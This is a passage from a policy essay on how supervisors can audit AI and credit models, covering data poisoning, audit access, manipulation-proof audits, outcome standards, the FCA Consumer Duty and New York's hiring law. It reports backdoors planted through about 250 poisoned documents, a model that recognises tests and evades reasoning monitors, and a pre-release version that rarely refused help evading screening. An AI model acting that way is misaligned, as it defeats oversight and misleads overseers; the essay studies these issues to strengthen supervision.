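A stricter option is to let lenders use only inputs that a regulator has approved. Gillis objects that a list of traditional inputs would exclude people whom those inputs already disadvantage. In 2010 about 11 per cent of American adults had no credit record, and another 8.3 per cent had one that a standard scoring model couldn't use. Rent and utility payments might show that some of them are good borrowers. The simulated lender's predictions also became less accurate with a short list of traditional inputs, and those inputs still correlate with race.

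Gillis concludes that regulators should stop relying on inputs and examine what the model produces. The main proposal is to run the lender's pricing rule on hypothetical borrowers. This tests the trained model and can be done before launch.

### Planted data

Language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from websites that anyone can edit. An attacker can plant documents there to create a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain phrase. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that about 250 planted documents were enough to make models of several sizes produce gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger phrase, although the largest model had learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Larger collections were therefore no safer in these experiments,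 because the attacker needed a roughly fixed number of documents rather than a fixed share of the text.

Sampling works well for finding errors in loan records but is close to useless for finding poisoned documents. If 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, an examiner who reads 10,000 at random has about a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing at least one, and would need to read about 277,000 for a 50 per cent chance. The examiner would also have to recognise a poisoned document when reading it.

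Software can screen every document, but it catches only what its designers built it to detect, and an attacker who can run the same software can rewrite a document until it passes. The examiner also cannot assume that enough good data will make a few planted documents harmless. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the number of planted documents mattered far more than their share of the text.

These laboratory experiments don't show how often anyone poisons a commercial model. An attacker would also find it harder to tamper with the lender's own repayment records than with public web pages, though a dishonest employee could do it. But the experiments are good evidence that a language model can be unsafe even when inspectors find nothing wrong with its training data, so someone has to test the model as well.

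### When the organisation rents its model

All these checks assume that the organisation under inspection can produce the data. A hospital that rents a language model to draft replies to patients usually can't, because the developer keeps the training data secret. The hospital can show the examiner its own instructions, the patient records that the system consults and any examples it used to adjust the model. Shen and colleagues left open whether added data should be checked differently from the original training data, and whether anyone could check the original data with access only to the model.

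In the illustrative case, 3,000 of the 5,000 deployments depend on upstream models, so asking each organisation for training data would usually fail, and the supervisor would have to ask the developers of the 20 upstream models instead. Article 74 of the AI Act gives national authorities access to the training data of high-risk systems where they need it for their work, but a general-purpose model inside such a system may come from a different company, perhaps one outside the EU. The Act also makes developers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training content, which can show that a developer used a certain collection of books but won't reveal 250 planted documents.

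The hospital can ask for a contractual promise that the developer obtained its data lawfully and screened them. The hospital can then sue the developer if the promise is false, but the examiner still has no independent evidence that it is true.

### Where checking the data pays off

Input bans are quick to check when the lender documents its inputs. If an examiner needs half a day to compare a list of variables with the training code, checking all 5,000 illustrative deployments takes 500 person-weeks, or about 11 examiners for a year, compared with 455 for full audits. An examiner can also verify that an algorithm does not take race as an input, whereas a loan officer who sees the applicant cannot prove that race played no part in the decision. Gillis accepts both advantages. A lender that openly charges older people more because of their age is breaking the law, and a regulator has no reason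 to wait for a pattern in its loans before stopping it.

Gaps in representation are worth finding early when the harm is serious and slow to appear. For example, a hospital might plan to use a skin cancer model trained on very few images of dark skin. An examiner can find this gap in an afternoon if someone recorded skin tone. Evidence from patients, in the form of missed cancers, might take years to build up. The examiner can't tell how many cancers the model would miss, but can require more images or a separate test on dark skin before the hospital starts using it.

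Training data can be obtained or used in ways that violate privacy or copyright, and regulators cannot detect this from a model's error rates or approval rates. A clinic that hands over patient records without legal authority has wronged its patients even if the resulting model is excellent, and a developer that copies pirated books may have infringed copyright before training begins. Gillis and colleagues favour checking before training when collecting or storing the data is dangerous, as with biometric data that could leak. Violations are also harder to correct after training, because deleting a patient's file does not delete what the model learned from it. In 2023, Shen and colleagues listed correcting models already in use, including methods for making them "unlearn" data, among the problems that needed more research.

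## Inspecting the model

The examiner also has to test the finished loan model, because the records of past borrowers can't show how it treats an applicant. In a model audit, the examiner decides which claim to test, obtains access, chooses test cases, runs them, compares the results with a limit, and reports the findings. The examiner's choices in these steps can change the verdict.

### The steps of an audit

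An examiner can test whether the lender's model approves applicants over 60 at a rate within three percentage points of the rate for younger applicants with similar finances. The claim that the model is "fair" is too vague to test. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, want auditors to use published criteria and evidence that can show whether a system meets them. They work at BABL AI, a firm that sells such audits, so they know the practice well but also have an interest in it.

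Lam and colleagues' main example is New York City's hiring-tool law, which lets employers use an automated tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor must at least calculate how often the tool selects people of each sex and race. Someone still has to decide whether "selected" means getting an interview or getting the job. They also describe a tool that lists candidates over several pages, with recruiters much more likely to contact people on the first page. Two groups with similar scores could then have very different chances of being contacted, and an audit of the scores alone would miss the difference.

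The examiner can test the model on past applications or invented ones. Past applications show who really applies, but may include few people from a small group. Invented ones allow paired tests and stress tests, but may describe implausible people, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of credit history. New York's rules allow invented data only if there is too little past data for a statistically significant result. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024), the rules don't explain how to build the invented data or judge significance. The rules also forbid auditors to guess anyone's race or sex, so candidates who did not state theirs are left out of that part of the calculation.

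The examiner then runs the cases through the whole system, including the cut-off for approval, and records the model version. Suppose approval rates may differ by at most five percentage points between groups, and the model approves 60 per cent of 400 test applicants from one group and 53 per cent of 400 from another. The measured gap is seven points, but with so few cases the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 14. Cen and Alur compare this to a legal presumption. If the supervisor presumes that the lender complies, the evidence is too weak to find against the lender, but if the lender has to prove that its gap is below five points, it fails on the same evidence. With 10,000 cases per group, the margin of error shrinks to about 1.4 points, and a loan model can process that many in minutes.

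Lam and colleagues want the auditor to report which criteria the system met, what the audit left out and how confident the auditor is. They also prefer that the firm run the tests and the auditor verify the evidence, partly because auditors are poor judges of their own testing. This saves outside auditors a lot of time, but the firm could then choose test cases that favor its system. A supervisor could reduce that risk by repeating some of the tests with cases the supervisor chooses.

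The EU's AI Act relies on the firm even more. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, providers of credit-scoring and hiring systems do this themselves. They check their quality management system and technical documents against the Act, then sign a declaration that the AI system complies. An outside body takes part only for some biometric systems and for products, such as many medical devices, whose own safety laws require one. So when these duties begin to apply to the lender's model in December 2027, the lender could launch it without anyone outside the company testing it.

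### What each kind of access can show

An examiner may see only the model's answers, or also its internals, or also the documents and people behind it.

| Access | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Gaps between groups, the effect of changing one characteristic, common failures | Why the model gave an answer, and failures that nobody thought to test for |
| The model's internals | Which inputs the model uses, which inputs are likely to make it fail, hidden abilities | Why the developers built it this way, and how staff use its answers |
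| Documents and developers | What the developers trained the model to predict, earlier test results, known faults | How the finished model behaves |

Cen and Alur consider access to a model's answers the minimum for a meaningful audit. The same training data and methods can produce models that behave quite differently, so the examiner has to test the one the lender will use. The lender doesn't have to reveal trade secrets for this test.

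Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) explain in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor who can only query a system has far too many possible inputs to try, so the results depend on which ones the auditor thinks of. The auditor also can't test the system's parts separately. If a hospital's chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may come from the language model or from a filter in front of it, and the difference matters if the filter ever fails.

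An auditor with access to a model's internals, including the numerical weights learned in training, can calculate which changes to an input would most affect the output. This finds failures faster than trial and error. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether it has abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal. Developers worry about leaks, so Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any test on the model without being able to copy it.

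Documents can expose a bad goal that would take a long time to notice from a system's outputs. Around 2017, as Cen and Alur recount, Facebook's news feed began weighting emoji reactions five times as heavily as likes when ranking posts. The company's data scientists later found that posts attracting the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic content. The public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. An auditor who had read the ranking formula could have asked about the weighting years earlier, though the formula alone would not have shown how much misinformation it spread.

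*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how much confidence auditors can have in developers of the most advanced models at each level of access. An audit that lasts a few weeks and relies mostly on the company's answers can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal. It can't detect deliberate concealment because the auditors largely take the company's statements at face value. Auditors who spend months at the company, see some of the internals and interview staff can also catch it reporting only favourable test results. Brundage and colleagues think that ruling out determined deception would take continuous monitoring that is not yet feasible.

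Even the best-placed auditor misses some of a system's behaviour. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that a company's internal teams have the deepest technical access, but users and outside researchers often observe behaviour that never appears in controlled tests. For a supervisor with thousands of systems, Cen and Alur's position is the more practical starting point, because nobody can tailor an audit to the internals of every model. Casper and colleagues give good reasons to go further when a failure could be severe.

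### Summarising a model that is too complex to read

An examiner with full access to a model may still not understand it. A modern credit model may combine hundreds of variables in thousands of small rules, so the examiner usually works from a summary, such as a list of the variables that matter most. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) examines what such a summary should contain.

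They treat regulation as a game. The lender wants the most accurate predictions of who will repay. The regulator also wants accuracy, but cares about something else too, such as a small gap between racial groups. The regulator can't read the lender's full model and sees only a simple linear formula that approximates its predictions from a few variables. It can dictate the weights in this formula, and the lender then chooses everything that the formula leaves out. The resulting model is:

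prediction = the regulator's formula + the part of the lender's preferred model that no such formula captures

Blattner and colleagues illustrate this with a manager who scores job applicants only on whether they have a degree and whether their CV has gaps. If the company sees only how a degree affects the score, it controls that effect, but the manager can still penalise gaps as heavily as they like. If women have more gaps than men, the company's rule leaves much of their disadvantage in place. In that case, the company should ask about gaps instead, even if degrees explain more of the overall score.

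The general result is that the summary should describe where the firm's interest differs from the public's. Many tools for explaining models pick the variables that best describe the model's average behaviour. A regulator worried about racial gaps should instead pick the variables that best predict race, and one worried about recessions should pick those that identify who would default in a recession. Some of these are the kind of variables that Gillis removed from the simulated lender's model, but here the lender keeps them and the regulator limits their effect.

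The alternative is to require a model simple enough for the regulator to read in full. Blattner and colleagues prove when each approach is better for the regulator. They compare how well a few variables can approximate *L* − *R*, the difference between the lender's preferred predictions and the regulator's, with how well a few variables can approximate *R*, the regulator's preferred predictions. Allowing a complex model and restricting its summary is better if the approximation of *L* − *R* has the smaller average squared error. The regulator should therefore allow complexity when its disagreement with the lender is easier to describe than the model it wants, but a simple model is safer if the disagreement is large and hard to describe.

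They tested this on about 300,000 credit files of Americans who opened a credit card in 2012. The models predicted whether each person would default within two years. The complex models used all 518 variables in each file, while the simple models and the regulator's summaries used five. The table shows results on files that were not used to train the models, assuming the lender approves everyone with at least an 85 per cent predicted chance of repaying. The gap is the approval rate of non-minority borrowers minus that of minority borrowers. The error is the average squared difference between the predicted chance of repayment and the actual outcome, so lower is better.

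| Model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no restriction | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.00 | 0.1142 |
| Complex, with limits on a general summary | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, with limits on a targeted summary | 0.04 | 0.1031 |

The targeted summary almost eliminated the gap in approvals, and the model still predicted better than either simple model. This is good evidence against requiring simple models in consumer lending. But the gap in average predicted repayment fell only from about 10 points to 4. A lender that also used the predictions to set interest rates could still charge minority borrowers more.

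In the recession test, Blattner and colleagues added people whom card companies had recently refused, and assumed that all of them would default in a bad economy and none in a good one. Restricting the summary reduced the error in the bad economy from 0.178 to about 0.156. The targeted summary was barely better than the general one, because mostly the same variables predict default in both economies. The lender also gave up more accuracy in the good economy, where its error rose from 0.093 to about 0.124, which was worse than the 0.104 of its own simple model.

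The data have some weaknesses, since Blattner and colleagues inferred race from names and addresses, and everyone in the racial-gap test had already been approved for a card. A bigger difficulty for a supervisor is that the regulator in the study knows which weights to demand because it built its own preferred model from the same data. A supervisor could perhaps do this once for credit cards and once for mortgages, but hardly for each of 5,000 deployments.

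### Why passing a test does not settle other cases

If a car protects its passengers in a crash at 56 km/h, it will probably protect them at 40 km/h, because slower crashes involve less force. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) that safety tests depend on this kind of causal theory, and that no such theory exists for deep learning, the method behind large language models. They imagine a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. In the regulator's test, every dangerous request contains the word "help" and no safe request does. A toy that has only learned to refuse requests containing that word gets a perfect score, but then answers a child's dangerous request that doesn't contain it.

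If an examiner draws 3,000 real cases at random and finds no serious error, the error rate on similar cases is probably below 0.1 per cent, whether or not anyone understands the model. Pollsters and drug trials rely on the same logic. Stanovsky and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that nobody can know whether such a test predicts future behaviour, however large it is. Their argument is also weaker for simple credit models, whose inputs and weights people can read.

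Passing a test on a random sample shows much less about a model than people tend to assume. Even an error rate of 0.1 per cent would mean 10,000 errors in ten million uses. An error rate estimated from a sample also applies only to cases like those in the sample, so it stops holding if, for example, a lender moves into a new region or someone searches for inputs that make the model fail. Testing every possible input is impossible, since even 30 yes-or-no questions have over a billion possible combinations of answers.

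Stanovsky and colleagues would require a person to approve decisions in high-risk uses, and would require sellers of low-risk systems to warn users about failures the sellers can't prevent. Human approval helps only if the person has the time and information to disagree with the model.

### Tests that a firm or a model can recognise

A firm that knows which queries come from an auditor can treat them differently, so the examiner can no longer assume that the model gives customers the same answers as it gives in the audit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators were using to find scam advertisements, and removed the advertisements that those searches found. The regulators then saw fewer scam advertisements, and Meta did not have to check its advertisers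 systematically.

Small audits are especially easy to distort. Godinot and colleagues calculate that in a test of two groups of 200 people each, changing two answers is enough to hide a gap of one percentage point. To catch this, the auditor can include cases where it already knows the model's normal answer. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) found that this knowledge helps reveal manipulation as long as the auditor keeps it private.

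Godinot and colleagues add another protection. The provider must commit to answers for a large pool of cases, and the auditor then reads a sample of them using *private information retrieval*, a cryptographic method that keeps the provider from learning which answers the auditor read. Because a dishonest provider can't target only those answers, it has to change many more, which makes it more likely to change one that the auditor already knows.

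They calculated the effect for a provider that hides half of a gap from an auditor with 50 known answers. In data on credit card clients, the chance of catching a provider that hid a gap between men and women rose from 20 to 36 per cent. For a racial gap in COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending, it rose from 68 to 90 per cent. In social media posts where one language group made up only 8 per cent of the pool, it rose from 1.5 to 2.8 per cent. The method takes few resources and clearly helps, but in the credit example a dishonest lender would still have escaped detection more often than not. The method also helps least with small groups, which often most need protection.

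A simpler remedy is for a supervisor with legal powers to demand a copy of the model and run it on its own computers. The supervisor can then feed in some past applications from the lender's decision log and check whether the copy reaches the same decisions that customers received. If the decisions differ, the lender has to explain why.

Even an honest firm can't guarantee that a test of an advanced language model resembles real use, because the model may detect that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports increased signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

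The advanced language models that hospitals and employers use, particularly as agents, may recognise a test and behave differently during it. A lender's model that only turns numbers about an applicant into a risk score doesn't have this problem. Testers can make tests harder to recognise by using realistic tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, covers simulations based on the company's own use of its coding agent, Codex. As models improve, however, good results in artificial tests are becoming weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

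### When the model changes after approval

An audit describes one version of a model. Brundage and colleagues warn that its conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, so that the finding lapses automatically when those conditions change. If every update needed a new audit, firms would have a reason to postpone updates, including those that fix faults.

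The US Food and Drug Administration can avoid this for medical devices. Since a change in the law in December 2022, it has been able to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. Under guidance it finalised in December 2024 for devices that use AI, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will carry out and test each one, and what benefits and risks it expects. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan. A change outside the plan may need one.

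Suppose a company sells a model that finds signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the model on images from new brands of scanner, as long as the new version still finds at least 95 per cent of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans. The plan would not allow the company to sell the model for finding tumours.

The EU's AI Act has a similar provision. A substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, but if a system continues to learn after launch, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. In the lender's case, the lender would approve its own plan.

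A supervisor could use such plans for loan models that lenders retrain every quarter. It would examine the plan once, then check only that the lender had followed it. The limit on lost accuracy should be measured from the version the supervisor originally approved. If each version only had to be within one percentage point of the last, accuracy could fall by eight points in two years without breaking the rule. The supervisor would also need to replace the test cases periodically, because a lender that reuses them for every update will gradually fit its model to them.

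Plans work less well for rented models. A hospital can't describe in advance how a developer will change the language model behind its chatbot, and may not hear about a change until after it happens. It could ask for a contract requiring the developer to give notice and keep the old version available while the hospital tests the new one.

### Finding faults before launch

Despite these limits, an examiner can test a model before it has affected anyone. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, gives a recent example in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). On 26 October, OpenAI gave it several versions of the model, including one without the separate filters that normally block dangerous requests. SecureBio found that this version rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, which earlier models had refused. OpenAI supplied an updated version that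 refused every such request in the test, and released the model on 17 November.

SecureBio could not have found the fault by testing only the finished product, because the versions with all the normal protections refused throughout. Customers' results would not have revealed it either while the filters worked. The whole assessment, up to the final report, took less than three weeks.

A supervisor can also give every model the same test. Two lenders' approval rates are hard to compare because different people apply to them, and a lender in a poor district may refuse more applicants even if it uses the same model as other lenders. If the supervisor submits the same 10,000 invented applications to both, any difference in the answers comes from the lenders' systems. Cen and Alur point out that such a test still works if a lender replaces its decision trees with a neural network, since the examiner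 doesn't need to know about the change. The systems must accept the same kind of application, so a test for loans can't be used on hospital software.

Testing the model also helps the examiner tell a bad choice of model from bad luck. If more borrowers default than the lender expected, the examiner can train another model on the same records and see whether it would have done better. Blattner and colleagues warn that a regulator who only punishes bad results may make lenders overly cautious, which could mean refusing people who would have repaid. They would combine limits on the model before use with fines for bad results afterwards.

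## Writing an outcome standard that can be enforced

A supervisor can't fine a lender for bad results until it has defined a bad result. The definition has to be exact enough for the lender to know in advance what would break the rule, and for two examiners with the same records to reach the same conclusion.

### Whose outcomes, and which measure

A standard that counts only customers leaves out rejected applicants, the people a faulty loan model is most likely to harm. The supervisor should also count people rather than applications, so that someone who applies five times counts once.

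Choosing a measure is harder, because nobody can observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The supervisor needs a substitute that someone can check. Suppose the supervisor writes an affordability test, and a reviewer applies it to a random sample of the lender's approved and refused files. Applicants who pass count as qualified, and refusing one of them counts as an error. The supervisor can still calculate two quite different rates from the same errors, as these illustrative figures show.

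| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 800 | 400 |
| Qualified applicants refused | 40 | 20 |
| Unqualified applicants refused | 200 | 600 |
| Errors as a share of qualified applicants | 5% | 5% |
| Errors as a share of all refusals | 16.7% | 3.2% |

Qualified applicants are wrongly refused at the same rate in both groups, but wrongful refusals make up five times as large a share of all refusals in the first group. Both calculations are correct, but the rate among qualified applicants reflects the harm better because it is the chance that someone who should get a loan doesn't get one. The share of refusals depends heavily on how many unqualified people apply.

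Other industries need other measures. For a model that looks for strokes in brain scans, the supervisor could use the share of confirmed strokes it missed. For a vehicle fleet, the supervisor could use injury crashes per million kilometres. A hospital chatbot produces no such record, so clinicians would have to grade a random sample of its replies, and the hospital would have to pay for their time.

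### A level, a gap or a change

A standard can limit the level of a measure, the gap between groups or the change from a baseline. Suppose a supervisor is considering three rules for the share of qualified applicants that a lender refuses. The first limits the overall rate to 5 per cent, the second limits the gap between two groups' rates to two percentage points, and the third limits any rise in the overall rate to one point a year. Suppose also that the two groups have equal numbers of qualified applicants and that the overall rate was 6 per cent in the year before the table starts.

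| Year | First group | Second group | Overall | Level rule | Gap rule | Change rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 7% | 6.5% | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| 2 | 2% | 5% | 3.5% | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| 3 | 4.5% | 5% | 4.75% | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The same lender breaks a different rule each year. It breaks the gap rule only in year 2, which is the best year for applicants. In year 3 it closes the gap by wrongly refusing more people from the first group, which helps nobody and breaks only the change rule. But a change rule alone is too lenient on lenders that start badly, since one that wrongly refuses 20 per cent of qualified applicants could do so forever without breaking it. A supervisor will usually need at least two of the three rules.

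The length of the period matters because averages can hide short failures. If a faulty version of a lender's model refuses 10 per cent of qualified applicants for one month, and the rate is 2 per cent in the other eleven, the average for the year is about 2.7 per cent and the lender passes. Monthly figures would show the fault, provided there are enough applicants each month to distinguish it from chance variation.

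The supervisor could base the limit on the rate at which other lenders wrongly refuse qualified applicants, or on the rate for the lender's own loan officers before it adopted the model. If the officers wrongly refused 8 per cent of qualified applicants and the model refuses 6 per cent, a 5 per cent limit that covers only models might lead the lender to return to its officers, who make more errors. The limit should therefore apply to the lender's decisions however it makes them.

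The lender can report its own results most easily because it holds the records, but it also gains most from errors in its favour. A reasonable compromise is for the lender to hand over its decision log and for the supervisor to draw the sample and do the calculation. The rule might read: "In each quarter, a lender may refuse no more than 5 per cent of the qualified applicants in any listed group, and the rates for any two groups may differ by no more than two percentage points." It would need several more pages to define a qualified applicant and a listed group.

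### The Consumer Duty

Britain's Consumer Duty, written by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and in force since July 2023, is the fullest working example of outcome-based regulation in finance, and it leaves most of these choices to firms. The FCA supervises how British financial firms treat their customers. The Duty requires those firms to act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives, as Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes new webpage about the Consumer Duty* (2026) explains.

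The Duty has four outcomes: products and services, price and value, consumer understanding, and consumer support. The lender must offer loans that suit its borrowers, at a price that is reasonable for what they get. Borrowers must be able to understand the terms and get help without needless obstacles.

The rules in the FCA's *The Consumer Duty* (2024) require a firm to regularly monitor the outcomes its retail customers receive. Its board must review and approve a report on the results at least once a year. Although the Duty regulates by outcomes, it sets no outcome standard, such as a maximum rate of wrongful refusals or a maximum gap between groups. Each firm defines good outcomes for its own products and chooses its own thresholds.

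The FCA's *Outcomes monitoring* (July 2026) found that many firms had set thresholds without being able to explain why crossing them meant harm. The regulator had read board reports, requested information from firms and surveyed 56 of them. One firm had thresholds for complaints, client retention and other measures but couldn't consistently explain their basis. Some firms used measures of their own activity, such as conversion rates, instead of measuring outcomes. A conversion rate shows what share of potential customers bought the product, and it can rise because the firm misled them.

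The FCA also found firms that combined all vulnerable customers into one figure, which could hide poor treatment of people with health problems if people with money problems were doing well. Another firm agreed on actions to fix its customer support, but later evidence showed that it was still passing customers between agents.

Other examples were better. One firm studied the applicants it had rejected, found that some of its sales channels were sending many people without enough income or savings, and ended two paid affiliate relationships. Another added a chat service, partly run by AI, and cut its average first response time from 22 hours to under two minutes. The FCA lists this as good practice, although a chatbot can reply quickly without helping. The fall in average resolution time, from four days to under three hours, is better evidence that customers were helped, as long as the firm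 wasn't closing queries it hadn't resolved.

Earlier reviews found much the same. According to Insurance Age's *FCA reveals review findings of first annual Consumer Duty board reports*, the regulator read reports from 180 firms, and some of their plans lacked deadlines, people responsible for them, or clarity about what data would show a good outcome. Insurance Age's *FCA finds ineffective monitoring of outcomes for vulnerable customers* reports that most of the firms in another review couldn't show that they monitored vulnerable customers' outcomes effectively and acted on the results.

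The FCA doesn't say how many firms have each weakness, so we can't tell whether monitoring is improving. But a firm that chooses its own threshold has a reason to choose one it will pass. And if two lenders choose different thresholds, the supervisor can't use them to decide which to visit first.

The FCA enforces the Duty. Simmons & Simmons' *Consumer Duty View+* (2026) counted 11 investigations involving the Duty that were open in July 2026, six of them into home and travel insurance. The FCA had also used reports by outside experts, known as Skilled Persons, 30 times in the three years since the Duty began.

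The FCA wants to make the Duty less burdensome and has proposed limiting each firm's monitoring to its own role and activities, with final rules expected in early 2027. This would save firms from collecting data that nobody uses. But it could leave a gap if a broker's AI system steers people to the wrong lender, since the broker and the lender might each find nothing wrong with their own part.

### Guidance on AI instead of rules

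The FCA has declined to write rules specifically for AI. It told Parliament's Treasury Committee that it would remain "technology-neutral, principles-based, and outcomes-focused", in the words of BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services* (2025). Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* reports that the FCA has also argued its existing rulebook is flexible enough to apply to AI. Flexibility is a good reason to avoid detailed rules about models, which firms keep replacing, but a weak one to avoid numerical outcome standards. A limit on wrongful loan refusals, for example, would mean the same thing whatever model the lender used.

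According to Linklaters, the committee concluded in January 2026 that this wait-and-see approach exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. It wanted practical guidance by the end of the year.

The FCA published that guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), on 19 October. It explains how existing rules apply to AI and gives examples of good and poor practice from supervision, talks with industry, and schemes in which firms try out AI with the regulator's support. It covers the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). Wraight (2026), in *Data Quality for AI Governance*, reported that the regulator found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. The regulator also warned firms about relying too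 heavily on AI providers, according to O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*.

The FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) in November, setting out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* notes that the Duty remains unchanged even after the Mills Review, the FCA's study of AI in retail finance.

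David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thinks the October guide does little to clarify what the regulator expects (Investment Week, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). Yet lawyers expect the FCA to crack down on AI failings it detected at more than 200 firms (Law360, *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*). If both are right, firms could face penalties for missing a standard they can't identify. The main problem with leaving out the number is that the lender can choose its method but learns whether its results were good enough only when an examiner objects.

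### New York's hiring law

New York City did almost the reverse with its hiring-tool law, Local Law 144, which it has enforced since July 2023. The law prescribes in detail how to measure bias but sets no limit on it. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that employers must get a yearly bias audit, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool. Employers that don't can face civil penalties.

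The main figure in a bias audit is the *impact ratio*:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the group selected most often

Suppose a tool selects 200 of 500 men and 90 of 300 women for interviews. The selection rates are 40 per cent and 30 per cent, so the impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the overall median. This measure can miss a large gap if recruiters interview only the top 5 per cent, because two groups could have equal shares above the median but very different shares in the top 5 per cent.

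Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.2 has complied with the audit requirement and can keep using the tool, unless doing so breaks another law.

Even with a limit of 0.8, a supervisor would have to look at the selection rates as well as the ratio, because the ratio can mislead when the rates are very high or very low. If a tool selects 99 per cent of men and 90 per cent of women, the ratio is 0.91 and the tool passes, but women are ten times as likely as men to be rejected. If it selects 2 per cent of men and 1 per cent of women, the ratio is 0.5 and the tool fails, although the rates differ by only one percentage point.

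The city has struggled to enforce even the duty to publish. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller released an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. Among 32 companies, the department had found one problem, while the state's auditors found 17 possible violations, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its reviews.

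The 17 are potential violations, and one company may account for several. They concern whether employers followed the law's procedures, so neither figure measures how many tools treat men and women differently. Still, one against 17 is a poor result for a department that mostly had to check whether employers had published a document.

Part of the explanation is that the department had particular trouble finding violations when employers didn't disclose that they used AI or didn't post an audit, according to the Comptroller's statement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. If an employer's website has no bias audit, the employer may not use an AI tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may be ignoring the law. Applicants can't help much, because they often don't know that a tool screened them. The city could require every large employer to file a statement each year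 saying which AI tools it uses, if any, and compare the statements with software sellers' customer lists.

The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the department has committed to adopting most of them, according to DCI Consulting. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. Illinois has gone further since January 2026, requiring employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and banning discriminatory uses (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026), so employers there can't comply by disclosure alone.

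### Meeting the measure and missing the purpose

When a fine depends on a number, a firm has a reason to improve that number in the cheapest way it can find. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that could detect an official emissions test, partly from steering wheel movements. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

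New Zealand's leaking buildings are a less familiar case and perhaps a more worrying one for a supervisor, because the failure didn't depend on cheating. A 1991 law replaced detailed building rules with a code that stated results. Walls had to keep out water that could cause damage, and builders could choose how. Many fixed sheets of cladding directly onto timber frames with no gap for drainage, and later rules let them use untreated timber. Water got in, was trapped, and rotted the frames, but the walls still looked dry when inspectors checked new houses. In 2009 consultants to the government estimated that the problem affected about 42,000 homes and would cost NZ$11.3 billion. By then many of the building companies had closed. The code described the right result, but nobody could measure it until years after the builder had been paid.

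A lender could meet a limit on wrongful refusals without lending to any more people. Suppose the limit is 5 per cent and the lender wrongly refuses 80 of 1,000 qualified applicants, or 8 per cent. It then adds an eligibility checker to its website, which discourages 40 of those 80 people from applying. The lender now refuses 40 of 960 qualified applicants, or 4.2 per cent, which meets the limit even though the same 80 people still have no loan. The lender could also record refusals as withdrawals, or approve people at interest rates so high that they decline.

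The supervisor can prevent much of this by counting people from their first contact with the lender, including those who only used the checker. It can also pair measures so that cheating on one shows up in another, for example by checking interest rates alongside approvals. Volkswagen's software would have been of little use if regulators had routinely measured emissions on the road, and the supervisor can similarly calculate the lender's results from real decisions. The supervisor has to publish the limit, but it can keep secret which files it will check.

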